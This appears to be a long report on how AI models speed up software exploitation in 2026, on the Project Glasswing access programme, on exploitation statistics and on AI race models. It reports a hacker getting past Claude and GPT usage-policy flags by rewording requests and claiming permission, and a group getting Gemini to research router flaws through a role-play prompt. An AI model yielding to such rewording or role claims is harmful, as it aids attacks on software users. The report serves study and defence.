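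*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole effort against Firefox cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic offline copy of the web for the model to attack in. A gang starting from nothing would pay somewhere between the two figures, and would pay the setup cost only once. For comparison, Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered up to $3 million in 2024 for a way into Chrome. That price was for a secret that might last for years, while an exploit built from a published fix stops working as soon as the victim updates.

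The six successes are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because the releases came out within about six weeks of each other and shared most of their code. On the most recent releases, a flaw taken from a published fix gave the model only limited control inside the browser. To reach the visitor's files, the model also needed an unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered in every attempt. Epoch AI reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. According to KIberblick, the researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks at least substantially harder, but don't know whether such attacks would still work.

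GLM-5.3 also failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of attempts. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since a better prompt or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped any of it. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Better safeguards on Z.ai's service would have helped little, since an attacker can run the model on rented machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on security tests. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview therefore probably gave defenders months of extra time. Mozilla used that time well, but most software makers could not use it at all.

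### Patch-reading tools and rumors

Attackers have begun to build the kind of tool that the two studies simulated. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google uncovered an AI framework designed to analyze security patches and generate exploits from them.

An attacker may not even need the fix to find the flaw. In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a security fix for discussion. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving probes for that kind of flaw, according to the programmer Willison's (2026) summary of his account. When Madhavapeddy then tried the search himself, his own AI agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", as quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). One of Anthropic's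 models refused the task, so he switched to one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The ten-minute figure comes from one website, and a script that watches public code for security-related words could have sent those probes without any analysis of the flaw. The second observation is more worrying because projects often warn the companies that depend on them, in confidence, before a fix is public, and a vague leak from such a warning could now be enough.

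If an agent can find a flaw from a rumor, it might soon find it without one. The published fix would then save the attacker only the work of searching the rest of the code, so less of the harm should be blamed on the fix. That saving is still considerable for a program as large as Firefox, but it may be close to nothing for a small library, where a maintainer who hides the fix mostly delays the defenders.

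### The argument that flaws will run out

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can win outright. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert effort looking for it, while defenders have to protect everything. Fuzzing didn't change this much, since some parts of a browser are hard to fuzz. AI models can now find the flaws that used to take an expert reading the code, so finding any flaw takes little effort and attackers no longer gain an advantage by spending months on the search.

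The team had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. They take this as a sign that stronger models will not uncover a new and endless kind of flaw. People designed Firefox in separate parts so that others could reason about it, and the team concludes that its "defects are finite".

A second version of the argument depends on how much of the code each side searches. When both search only a little of it, they rarely look in the same place, so most flaws an attacker finds are still unfixed. If defenders search thoroughly enough to find nearly every flaw, an attacker who searches just as hard will mostly find ones that defenders have already fixed.

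As tools improve for both attackers and defenders, the number of flaws attackers can use rises before it falls. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each side finds a share *x* of them at random. Attackers can use the flaws they find and defenders miss, which is 1,000 × *x* × (1 − *x*). If each side finds 5%, attackers have about 48 usable flaws, and if each finds half, they have 250. The number falls to about 10 only when each side finds 99%.

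Defenders should fare better in practice than in this simple model. Mozilla searched Firefox with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything like it. And if both sides use similar AI models, they will mostly find the same flaws, so defenders will have already fixed many of those attackers would have found.

New code is a problem for the argument, because developers add flaws while others remove them. Mozilla responds by scanning each change as it enters the shared code. New code usually spends some time in test versions before it reaches most users, which gives defenders time to remove new flaws. The same delay hurts defenders when the change is a fix. The Firefox team does worry that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and so add flaws faster than the scans remove them.

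Later models have kept finding flaws in Firefox. By early November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is well below April's 271, even though the model was newer, which fits the idea that fewer undiscovered flaws remain. But the two searches may have differed in effort, and some of the 81 may be in code that developers wrote after April.

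Epoch AI's study fits the argument less well. Six months after Mozilla's large sweep, an open-weight model found the same unpublished flaw in every attempt. If a cheap model could find it that reliably, either the flaw was introduced after the sweep or the sweep missed something fairly easy to find. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of the browser's hidden bugs.

The best evidence for the argument comes from curl, the data transfer program. Willison quotes its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, as saying in May 2026 that every flaw found in it in the last few years was of low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. Curl is far smaller than Firefox, and skilled people had examined it closely for years. Its record shows that a careful project can run low on serious flaws, but not how long a browser would take to do so.

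Most software is in worse shape than Firefox. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote in late October that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities was still rising exponentially and would take a long time to level off. Small projects like Rclone, a popular tool for copying files to cloud storage, cannot put 100 people on the fixes. Rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Its maintainer said about three quarters of the reports contained something that needed attention.

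Slow updates are the most serious objection because they matter even if the argument is right. Firefox downloads its updates in the background and asks only for a restart, so it is close to the best case. Epoch AI's researchers worry more about phones and home routers, where updates can take weeks or months. Xiao and colleagues add industrial control systems and medical devices, which may wait for scheduled maintenance or for the manufacturer. If a router runs an old copy of a program that defenders have searched thoroughly, attackers can use every fix to that program as a guide to attacking the router. Exhausting the flaws would therefore make old copies of the software more dangerous, even though it would secure new ones.

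### Releasing faster, hiding fixes and rewriting code

One response is to release updates more often. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, and Mozilla had moved its smaller Firefox updates from monthly to weekly before Anthropic's test came out. But weekly releases did not stop GLM-5.3. The six versions it broke were current for a total of 40 days, an average of less than a week each. A fix can enter the public code and still miss the next release while Mozilla tests it. Even if the fix makes that release, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours has most of the week left. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend moving fixes from test versions to the public release faster.

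Rushing fixes is also risky because they need testing, especially when AI writes them. Mierczuk and colleagues found that models sometimes changed how a program behaved while fixing a flaw. When an update breaks something, users learn to put off the next one, and a hospital that delays every update by a month gains little from a weekly release schedule.

Developers can also keep a fix private until the release is ready, which removes the part of the patch gap when users have no update to install. This would have taken away most of what GLM-5.3 had to work with. It would help less against attackers who compare finished releases, as the Windows results show, because users still take time to install updates. In an open-source project, it would prevent volunteers from reviewing the fix before it ships. As a smaller step, Ament and colleagues also suggest not publishing fixes for several flaws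 at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

Flaws that are kept private have to be fixed quickly. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find a flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. The flaw let outsiders run code on sites built with WordPress or Drupal. The researchers reported it on August 24. The PHP team acknowledged the report and began work on a fix on September 21, and released the fix on October 21, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces. For the 58 days between the report and the fix, secrecy was the only protection most sites had, and anyone with similar models could have found the same flaw.

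Many browser flaws come from code that reads or writes memory it should not touch. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by design. Mozilla helped to create Rust, but the Firefox team says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code, and Rust prevents only some kinds of flaw. AI could reduce the work of rewriting, but a rewrite also has to keep up with changes to the original. By November, AI agents had turned curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. In that time, according to Stenberg (quoted by Willison), the original project had made more than 200 bug fixes that none of the rewrites contained.

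Changes to a program's design can give some of the same protection sooner. After researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects, Mozilla permanently locked those objects instead of fixing each case. It later found many attempts at the same trick in the logs of its AI searches, and all of them had failed. Unlike an ordinary fix, this change is no less effective after attackers read it, at least for users who have installed it.

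## Project Glasswing and the record of real attacks in 2026

Anthropic chose not to sell Claude Mythos Preview, so Mozilla could search Firefox with it before attackers had anything like it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders in a program called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

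### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing is an example of differential access, which means giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it. Anthropic did this with a tool that finds software flaws. Security researchers have long done the same with information. For example, someone who finds a flaw in a photo viewer usually tells the company that makes it and waits for a fix before telling anyone else.

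Selling the model with a rule against attacks would not have been enough. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had not yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for such a model, and knew of no other developer that had. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Willison accepted Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

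The program began with about 50 partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, and required each to meet security standards before getting the model. Many of the new partners maintain code that other organizations depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so helping a small number of organizations can protect a large share of users.

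Project Glasswing still leaves most defenders out. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and volunteer maintainers will eventually need tools this strong. But each new partner is another place where access could leak, so Anthropic cannot widen the program very far without undermining its purpose.

### How long the lead lasts

Differential access is worth little if attackers catch up before defenders have fixed the flaws they found. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated how soon that might happen. It gave open-weight and closed models the same security tasks, matched each open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well, and measured the lag as the time between their release dates.

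Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. That is a lag of four months. AISI also ran models through a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI considers the second result weaker because it has few such networks, although attacking them is more like a real break-in. Neither test had anyone defending the system.

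The estimate of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten that AISI measured for most of 2025. Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3, the August model, six to seven months behind. The two estimates use different tests and different models, so they don't show that the gap is widening again. If the lag is four to seven months from April, attackers would have an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of projection, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and open-weight developers might take longer to repeat it. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months.

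Defenders have to find flaws, get them fixed, and install the fixes in that time. Suppose a software maker got Mythos Preview on April 7 and took a month to find a flaw in a library it uses, confirm it, and report it to the library's maintainers. In the coordinated disclosures described earlier, the median time from report to fix was 96 to 119 days, so the fix would come out between August 11 and September 3. With a four-month lag, attackers would have an equal model on August 7, before the fix came out. With a seven-month lag, users would have two to three months to install the fix before attackers had an equal model. Attackers would still have to look in the right place, which would give defenders some more time.

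Closed models that anyone can buy may shorten the lead further. AISI ranked the jump made by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also in April, alongside Mythos Preview's as one of the largest it had seen. Safeguards on such models don't always stop attackers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was careless, editing his résumé on the server he attacked from, and often gave the models only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and said he had permission.

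Uren concludes that keeping such models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should work on security instead. The case supports him on ordinary hacking, which no longer needs the best models. It is less relevant to Project Glasswing, because Mythos Preview stood out for its ability to find and exploit flaws that other models could not. Withholding the model could still delay attacks on such flaws by some months, which is all Anthropic claimed.

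### What came of 23,019 findings

Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many are presumably in the partners' own products, where outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to follow. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities there, an estimated 6,202 of them high or critical.

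Anthropic and independent security firms checked some of the suspected flaws by hand and confirmed 1,726 as genuine and 1,094 as high or critical severity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. By May 22, Anthropic had told 281 projects about 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes. Coopersmith (2026) quoted these figures from Anthropic's public dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list.

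The security company VulnCheck looked again in July. Its researcher counted 126 findings that had become CVEs, one of which attackers were known to have exploited (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Garrity also pointed out that Anthropic's public ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy. Garrity took this as a sign that both the danger and the program had been oversold.

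The small number of CVEs is less damning than it looks. The 126 are about 0.5% of the 23,019, but most of those were suspected flaws that nobody had checked. They are about 8% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to projects by May. Many of those reports were only two or three months old in July, and even ordinary flaws often take longer than that to fix. The CVE count also misses some fixes, since nine of the 97 flaws fixed by May had neither a CVE nor an entry in GitHub's similar catalogue. The lack of updates to the ledger is harder to excuse, because it prevents outsiders from telling whether Anthropic is still reporting flaws at the same rate.

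By VulnCheck's figures, attackers exploit roughly 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, so we would expect them to exploit about two of 126. They exploited one, which is too close to two to suggest that flaws found by Mythos Preview are safer or more dangerous to publish than others.

### Why found flaws stay unfixed

A volunteer who maintains a small image library and receives 20 AI-written reports has to work out which describe real flaws, fix those flaws without breaking the programs that use the library, and publish a new version. The makers of those programs then have to include the new version in their own updates, and a hospital that uses one of the programs has to install the update, perhaps on a machine that it can't switch off during the day. Mythos Preview speeds up the search for flaws, which comes before all of this. Mozilla needed more than 100 people to fix the flaws the search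 found in Firefox, and few open-source projects have nearly that many staff.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in May, when it wrote that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws. It planned to shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them, and many partners already use the model to write patches. In June, OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a program with Trail of Bits to improve the security of open-source software.

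Some flaws will stay open whatever the model's makers do, because companies stop writing updates for old routers and firewalls while customers still use them. In the first half of 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on such devices. Another CISA directive recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

Remediation coverage, the share of found flaws that get fixed, depends on who has to fix them. By May, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 6%. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers the organizations that use the software. They had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, even though attackers were already using these flaws and fixing them should be a high priority.

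Coverage can fall even when people fix more flaws. If a hospital fixes 38 of 100 such flaws one year and 40 of 154 the next, its coverage falls from 38% to 26%. A company that updates 990 of its 1,000 laptops has not "fully" fixed the flaw, though it has removed most of the risk.

A program that only finds flaws will therefore lower coverage unless the people who fix them also get help. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told British organizations to get ready for a large wave of patches to deal with decades of technical debt, meaning old shortcuts that developers had put off correcting. Google expected something similar. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicted that AI would eventually make code harder to attack than ever, after "a critical window of risk"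 while defenders were still repairing existing software.

### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

In VulnCheck's data, the number of new CVEs in the first half of 2026 was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited rose 10%, to 495. If defenders' AI were mainly supplying attackers with flaws, the two numbers should have risen at about the same rate. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, almost the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025.

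Attackers did get faster by another measure. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The number of attacks in the first month hardly changed, so the drop must come mostly from flaws that attackers used to take several months or a year to exploit. The share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%. VulnCheck's figures therefore give little sign that attackers were discovering more flaws on their own, but some sign that they were exploiting published ones sooner.

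Garrity also put together two lists of vulnerabilities found with the help of AI, one from Anthropic's disclosures and one from a tracking project at Berkeley. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. The rate for all vulnerabilities was 1.4%, so Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others.

The two rates measure slightly different things, though. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly exploited in those six months, including old ones, divided by the number newly published. It implies about 35,000 new CVEs, of which attackers exploited about 200, or 0.6%, within a month of publication. Most AI-found flaws are recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. AI-found flaws may well be attacked more often than other flaws of the same age, but with only 14 cases, it's hard to say by how much.

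There is also reason for caution because VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Its customers pay to learn which few of the thousands of new flaws need attention first, so its business benefits from findings that attackers ignore almost all of them and that attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck names its 79 sources for the first reports of exploitation, and the figures that don't make AI companies look good are no more suspect than the others.

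### Why Mandiant arrived at minus seven days

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, estimated that in 2025 attackers first exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before a fix was available. This differs from VulnCheck's median of 80 days after publication largely because the two companies measured differently.

Mandiant reports a mean, and VulnCheck reports a median. If attackers first used five hypothetical flaws 355 days before publication, 100 days before, 80 days after, 150 days after and 190 days after, the mean would be minus seven days and the median 80 days. One flaw that a spy agency kept secret for a year lowers the mean a lot but hardly moves the median. The two firms also count from different dates, Mandiant from the fix and VulnCheck from the CVE's publication. The example treats these as the same day, but in practice they can be weeks apart.

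The companies also look at different attacks. Mandiant investigates serious break-ins, often by skilled groups that use zero-days against large organizations. VulnCheck accepts reports from any source it considers reliable, and a third of the exploited flaws it recorded in early 2026 were in software for running websites, many of them in small WordPress add-ons. Attackers often start exploiting those flaws long after they are published. Mandiant's figure is therefore more relevant to a bank worried about spies, and VulnCheck's to a shop with a WordPress site.

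Mandiant's number covers 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Project Glasswing was not the reason attackers struck before fixes were available that year.

### What Google counted by August

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on September 30, 2026, was less reassuring than VulnCheck's account. Monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026). Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to about 18.

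Google's increase of about 70% and VulnCheck's of 10% are closer than they seem. VulnCheck compared six months with the previous six, when attacks had already been rising. Google compared eight months, including July and August, with the average for all of 2025. Their totals also differ because VulnCheck includes older flaws that attackers exploited for the first time, while Google's 141 were both published and exploited within the period. In both datasets, exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure.

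Most of the increase Google reported came from N-days. Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. Google suggested that attackers might be finding it easier to have AI compare software versions and read patches and security notices than to discover new flaws. The Firefox experiments show that the first method works.

Google also found that AI changes which flaws people find. Half of the flaws it judged likely to have been found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other CVEs (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Google attributed much of this gap to researchers pointing their agents at important systems. Disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but some of the rise came from more companies being affected and from several of them disclosing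 at the same time (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software shows how a defensive discovery can help attackers. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron AI found the flaw on its own. Within four days of its public disclosure, Google saw one group exploiting it, and five more followed within a week. The attackers stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things. Without the AI agent, nobody might have found the flaw for years, or a spy agency might have found it and told no one. The discovery left customers who installed the update in the first three days better off, but it may have left slower ones worse off.

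### AI in attacks from May to November

In May Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had built with AI. A criminal group had a program to bypass the second login step in a popular tool for managing computers, and the group planned to use it on a large scale. Google was confident that a model had helped because the code contained an invented severity score and unusually tidy, textbook formatting, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch, and the criminals' own errors had probably hindered them too. According to The Next Web, Google did not think its own model, Gemini, was involved.

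State-backed groups were using general-purpose models in the same period. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study vulnerabilities and test exploits, and a group linked to China got Gemini to research flaws in home routers by telling it to act as an expert.

Six months later, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The framework behind it, one of the patch-reading tools already mentioned, continually compares widely used software before and after each update. When it detects a fix, it identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it without human approval. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The operators left Russian comments in the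 code, but Google did not name a group or a state.

AI-written exploits often fail. After the PHP developers fixed two flaws on October 21, presumably including the one that Wiz had found with AI, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. Such failures do attackers little harm, but they can make the number of exploits online a misleading measure of the danger.

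The strongest statement about attacks as a whole came from the UK's NCSC, which said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Organizations in several sectors had reported break-ins by people using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs direct AI agents through an attack, though their makers originally designed them for testing defenses. ARTEX was getting the most attention. The others included Cairn and PentAGI, which Google had also seen in attacks on a US aerospace organization and on targets in Asia.

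Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had described a surge in the discovery of flaws, but *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true. Counts of exploited vulnerabilities record each flaw once, however many victims it has. A framework that breaks into 500 companies through a forgotten password or one old flaw adds at most one to the count. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

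| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garrity | 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, whatever their age | Up 10% on the previous six months |
| Mandiant | Flaws exploited in 2025, timed from the release of the fix | First attack seven days before the fix, on average |
| Greig on Google's data | 141 flaws published and exploited from January to August 2026 | About 18 a month, up from 10.5 in 2025 |
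| Martin on the NCSC's post | Attacks using AI since September 2026 | Marked rise |

### Reused defensive tools or general AI models

The attacks with ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI are the clearest offensive spillover on record, but the NCSC said the tools give a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. They search more thoroughly than a person, learn from each failure immediately and cost little, so an attacker can try many more targets. Nobody has measured how many of these attacks the same people would have carried out by hand.

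A framework is also of little use without a good model to direct it. According to the NCSC, attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or buy illegally resold access to commercial ones. The hacker in Uren's account got into at least 14 companies without a framework, by asking two commercial models for help. Attackers can also build their own frameworks, as the Russian-speaking group did, and Google saw a group linked to China working on one. If every public penetration-testing framework disappeared, attackers with good models could replace them fairly soon.

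For that reason, general AI models probably account for more of the rise in attacks than defensive research does. The frameworks most likely made the rise come sooner and spread to less skilled people. GLM-5.3 came out in August, the frameworks spread in the autumn, and the rise the NCSC reported began in September, so the model, the frameworks or both could have caused it.

Defensive research may have done more harm through the flaws and fixes it published than through its tools. The more flaws defenders find, the more N-days attackers can use, and N-days account for most of the increase Google reported. Some of these attacks would have happened without AI-assisted defense, since companies published fixes long before 2026 and attackers read them. The Russian-speaking group's system needs published fixes, but it would find plenty without Project Glasswing.

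The available data fit several explanations. Investigators who find an exploited flaw usually cannot tell whether the attacker read the fix, copied someone else's exploit or discovered the flaw independently. They infer the use of AI from traces such as odd comments in the code, which a careful attacker would delete. The frameworks used in these attacks are easy to detect, so investigators probably catch a larger share of AI-assisted attacks by careless criminals than by skilled spies. A flaw found by defenders counts as AI-found only if the finder says so, and Google thinks public data understate how many there are.

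The benefits are even harder to see. If a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in April that a criminal would have found in October, no database records the prevented attack. The record includes the one exploited flaw among Anthropic's 126 CVEs, but not any attacks that fixing the others prevented. Counts of exploited flaws therefore make defensive research look worse than it is, by an unknown amount.

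Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines on the internet to attract attackers, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks there on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. The public frameworks leave distinctive traces, so records from such machines could show what share of attacks come from ARTEX or Cairn. Researchers could also compare how often similar programs with and without a Glasswing scan were attacked over the following year. That would require Anthropic to publish which projects it scanned and when, and to update its ledger.

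## Forecasts of AI progress and the race between developers

Unlike the tools and fixes described so far, which helped attackers directly, forecasts of AI progress are dangerous mainly because publishing them can speed up a race between developers. Forecasters estimate, for example, how much computing power companies will use to train models in 2030, or when AI will do most jobs as well as people. They publish these estimates so that governments and the public can prepare, but rival developers read them too. Most of the work on whether this makes a race more dangerous is theoretical, and it concerns forecasts about AI itself, not AI systems that forecast wars or elections.

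### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model randomly assigns each team a capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

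Each team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's successful AI at 1 minus the enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the team minds losing. With an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, team A is ahead of team B by 0.2, and the enmity between them is 0.5. If A chose a safety of 0.6, B could win by choosing slightly less than 0.4, because giving up 0.2 of safety makes up for its lower capability. B would then have almost a 40% chance of a successful AI of its own, worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting A win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so B would lower its safety and race. If A chose 0.4 instead, B would have to go below 0.2 to win. That would be worth slightly less than 0.2, and letting A win would be worth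 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so B would have no reason to race. The highest safety A can choose without B racing is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, a developer with a lead of *D* can maintain a safety level of *D*/*e*, where *e* is the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.05 would let A maintain a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of a disaster would be 90%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, A could be completely safe. A could also be completely safe with its current lead if the enmity fell to 0.2.

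Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. The last sounds odd, but they had the AI research of 2013 in mind. Organizations then knew their staff and budgets but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

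| Enmity | Range of capabilities | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In every row, safety is highest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Such a team expects to win half the time anyway, and cutting corners on safety would spoil those wins. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks. With an enmity of 0.5, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6 if that capability is 0.9, but only 0.2 if it is 0.3.

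If teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the race can become safer or more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful and still beat a weak one, so a reckless team wins only when both are weak. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes when the teams are close in capability. Tripling the range of capabilities cuts the chance that both teams are weak to about a ninth of what it was, but cuts the chance that they are close only to about a third. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge in the last row of the table, although it is safer in the first.

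In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues warn that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This overstates their result, and later in the paper they acknowledge an exception when enmity between teams and the importance of capability are both low. They suggest encouraging teams to share information in that case and to keep it private otherwise. They also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

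Forecasts might also persuade new teams to enter the race. In the model, with public capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from 67% to 83%.

### When luck decides part of the race

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in its model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A number called decisiveness determines how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state that scores 0.2 higher than its rival wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5, and 98% when it is 20.

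Learning about rivals shows some states that they are too far behind to bother racing, and others that they are close enough to win with a small cut in safety. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains a state little, so the calming effect is larger and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. When the better score nearly always wins, close rivals cut their safety drastically and public knowledge can be more dangerous. In the paper's main example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two once decisiveness passes 6, the level at which a state that scores 0.2 higher wins about 77% of the time.

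Some results hold regardless of the role of luck. A race is never more dangerous when states don't know anyone's capability, including their own, than when each knows only its own. More enmity makes states less careful, whatever they know about capabilities. The race is also more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster, because each state then bears the full burden of its precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

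Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with real races, including the Cold War missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about the number of missiles his factories were producing, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think honest and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup. But after learning the truth, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so the bad estimate can't have been the only cause.

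Accurate information set off the Space Race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

The atomic bomb is the closest parallel to AI forecasting, because the change was in scientists' knowledge of whether the technology would work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates were good enough for the US government to forecast how long the bomb would take. Spending on the project rose to 0.4% of national income by 1944, and the government went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

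### What a forecast changes in the models

In both models, information means knowing how capable each developer is. Most AI forecasts are instead about the technology, such as how much progress a given amount of computing power will produce. A developer that learns this also learns how much progress its own resources can produce, and the race was safest when developers didn't know this. Forecasts may also increase decisiveness, because a company that knows how much progress an extra billion dollars will buy can be more confident that spending it will put it ahead.

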